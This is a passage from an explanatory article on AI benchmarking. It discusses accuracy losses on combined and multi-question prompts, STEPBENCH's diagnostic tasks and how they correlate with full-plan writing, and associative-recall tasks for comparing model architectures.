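| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

For the language models, the product of the scores on the two steps is almost identical to the share of problems on which both steps were right. Mistakes on the two steps were therefore close to independent, as the chain model assumes. The chain model still overestimates the combined score by 17 to 39 points, because the combined problem is harder than its two steps done one after the other.

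People did not have this difficulty. The 45 participants had no specialist training, and no one saw both a combined problem and its steps. Their score on the combined problems was slightly higher than the share of problems for which both steps were answered correctly, though with 180 problems the difference could be due to chance.

Alazraki and colleagues found little or no loss on two older benchmarks that combine steps of one kind, either two facts or two calculations. They suggest that problems mixing common sense with arithmetic are rare in training data, and that models respond to them as if they were purely mathematical. The numbers could also distract the model from working out which items count, since they appear in the combined problem but not in the commonsense question. Adding them to the commonsense question would show how much of the loss comes from distraction.

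The models in the table are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the largest of them did best on the combined problems, so the gap may well have shrunk since. A similar loss appeared when older models had to label texts and select their numbers in one reply, so the problem is not limited to this benchmark.

### Several tasks in one prompt

A stronger model can also lose accuracy when the tasks are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several independent questions into one prompt and scored each answer separately. For their main test, they used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked alone. They then measured its accuracy on single questions again in new runs, so that a drop caused by lucky answers during selection would not count as a loss from combining the questions.

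Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 points lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond when each prompt contained ten of them, and several smaller models lost much more. Nearly all the replies fit easily within the models' length limits, so the prompts were not simply too long.

The models were thinking less about each question. The number of reasoning tokens per question fell roughly as a power of *k*, the number of questions in the prompt:

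tokens with *k* questions / tokens alone ≈ kᵐ

The median value of *m* across models and datasets was −0.54. At that rate, each question in a prompt of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Long and short solutions shrank by about the same proportion, but performance fell most on questions that needed long solutions. It did not fall on datasets that needed little reasoning, such as factual questions with one-word answers.

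Most diagnostic items are of this easy kind, so a model could keep its scores on a diagnostic suite when the items share a prompt and still fail on harder work under the same conditions. A tester who wants to know how a model performs with a long list of instructions has to include some items that need extended reasoning.

Each model's failures were fairly predictable. Li and colleagues found that if a model's score on a question dropped in prompts of one size, it also tended to drop in prompts of another, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for noise. Between different models, the correlation was only 0.24, so a list of difficult combinations for one model would be of little use for another.

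### Five small tasks and a whole plan

The closest recent parallel to the Ask Me Anything suite is *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which turns each of 6,885 sets of wikiHow instructions into five diagnostic tasks. Models also write complete instructions for the same goals, so the diagnostic tasks and the full writing task cover the same material.

One set explains how to make cake flour. The cook measures a cup of ordinary flour, removes two tablespoons, replaces them with cornstarch and sifts the mixture five times. From instructions like these, the team built the following tasks:

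- Choose the last step from four options.
- Choose a step missing from any position, again from four options.
- Find a step that has been swapped for one from other instructions.
- Put shuffled steps back in order.
- Write the next step after a partial list.

The first four have stored answers. For written steps and full plans, a model judge checked for errors serious enough to prevent success. A plan for making cake flour fails if it calls for repeated sifting but leaves out the cornstarch, while a plan with harmless extra steps passes. The judge's verdict matched the majority verdict of three people on 82.5% of 200 plans.

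The team tested 12 models in 14 configurations, since they ran two of the models with two different settings each:

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Rank correlation with full plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step | 21.6% | 78.8% | 0.95 |
| Choose the missing step | 23.5% | 78.2% | 0.85 |
| Find the wrong step | 48.0% | 71.1% | 0.93 |
| Restore the order | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.96 |
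| Write the next step | 50.4% | 79.7% | 0.89 |
| Write the full plan | 11.2% | 92.1% | – |

The correlations are very high for such inexpensive tests. The correlations stayed above 0.80 when Rahmani and colleagues kept only one configuration per model, and when they excluded GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the best plans.

The published scores also allow a test of discriminant validity. Across the same 14 configurations, rank correlations between the ten pairs of diagnostic tasks range from 0.71 to 0.98 and average 0.87. The tasks' correlations with full plans average 0.92, so on average a small task predicts the other small tasks nearly as well as it predicts the whole. Choosing the last step and finding the wrong step rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Differences in the models' general ability could produce this whole pattern, so the results don't show that restoring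 the order of steps is a component of planning.

Scores on the missing-step task are the least closely related to performance on full plans, but this may be weak evidence of how important the task is. Six configurations scored within four points of the 25% expected from guessing, so their ranking on this task means little.

### Ranks and levels

Some pairs of models still differ in ways that a single measure of strength would miss. Cohere's Command A and Qwen3 14B wrote valid plans about equally often (67.4% and 66.2% of the time), but Command A found the missing step in 59.1% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 24.9%. A developer would learn something from this difference even if it didn't affect the finished plans.

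Another pair, two versions of Qwen3 4B, had similar scores on the diagnostic tasks but very different scores on planning. They scored 49.7% and 49.9% on finding the wrong step, and the first was slightly better at restoring the order. Yet the first wrote valid plans only 11.2% of the time, against 57.3% for the second. A rank correlation barely reflects such a failure because it uses only the model's rank, which was last. Unreadable outputs counted as failures, so a problem with the answer format might explain part of the gap.

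The scores also do not predict how often a model produces a valid plan. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the missing step 73.6% of the time, identified the incorrect step 66.5% of the time and restored the order 63.0% of the time. A naive use of the chain model would multiply these rates and predict valid plans 31% of the time, but the actual rate was 92.1%. The small tasks accept only the stored answer, but many goals can be reached by different steps in different orders. Some stored answers are also doubtful, since human annotators approved only 81.5% of a sample of the edited instructions.

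New material also changed how scores on the small tasks related to scores for full plans. On 214 sets of instructions that appeared in 2026, average scores fell by at most 1.4 points on the three tasks that involve choosing a step or finding the wrong one, but by 16.2 points for full plans. The ranking of the models stayed similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 across the tasks. Someone using the small tasks to pick the best model would still have chosen well, but would have overestimated how many full plans would work.

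Comparing results within one model would better test whether the component skills matter for the larger task. Rahmani and colleagues point out that their correlations apply to models, not to single sets of instructions. Suppose a model restores the order of steps for 60% of goals and writes valid plans for 80%. If its plans are valid for 90% of the goals whose steps it ordered correctly and 65% of the others, ordering predicts planning, and differences in model size can't be the reason. If the figure is 80% in both groups, the correlation across models probably arises because generally stronger models do better at both tasks. Goals with fewer steps may be easier in both tasks, so the comparison should use plans of similar length.

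### Recall tasks for comparing model designs

Researchers who use small tasks to compare model designs, as Zuhri and colleagues did, can hold size constant from the start by training models with the same number of parameters on the same data and changing only the design.

Associative recall is a common task for this purpose. The input is a list of pairs followed by the first member of one pair, such as "A 4 B 7 C 2 B", and the model has to produce "7". Predicting ordinary text can require similar recall. If a biography has introduced Robert Whitfield King, a model should predict "King" the next time "Robert Whitfield" appears, even if it never saw the name in training. A network with attention can look back at the earlier pair, but one that compresses its input into a fixed-size memory must eventually lose some pairs as the list grows.

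There is thus a clear reason to expect the small task to predict something about the larger one, while the correlations between finished models come with no such reason. To test this, researchers would rank the designs on recall, train larger versions on ordinary text, and check whether the ranking holds, especially on words that repeat something from earlier in the text. The list must also be long enough, because a test with eight pairs will rate two designs as equal if both can handle eight, even if one fails at 64.
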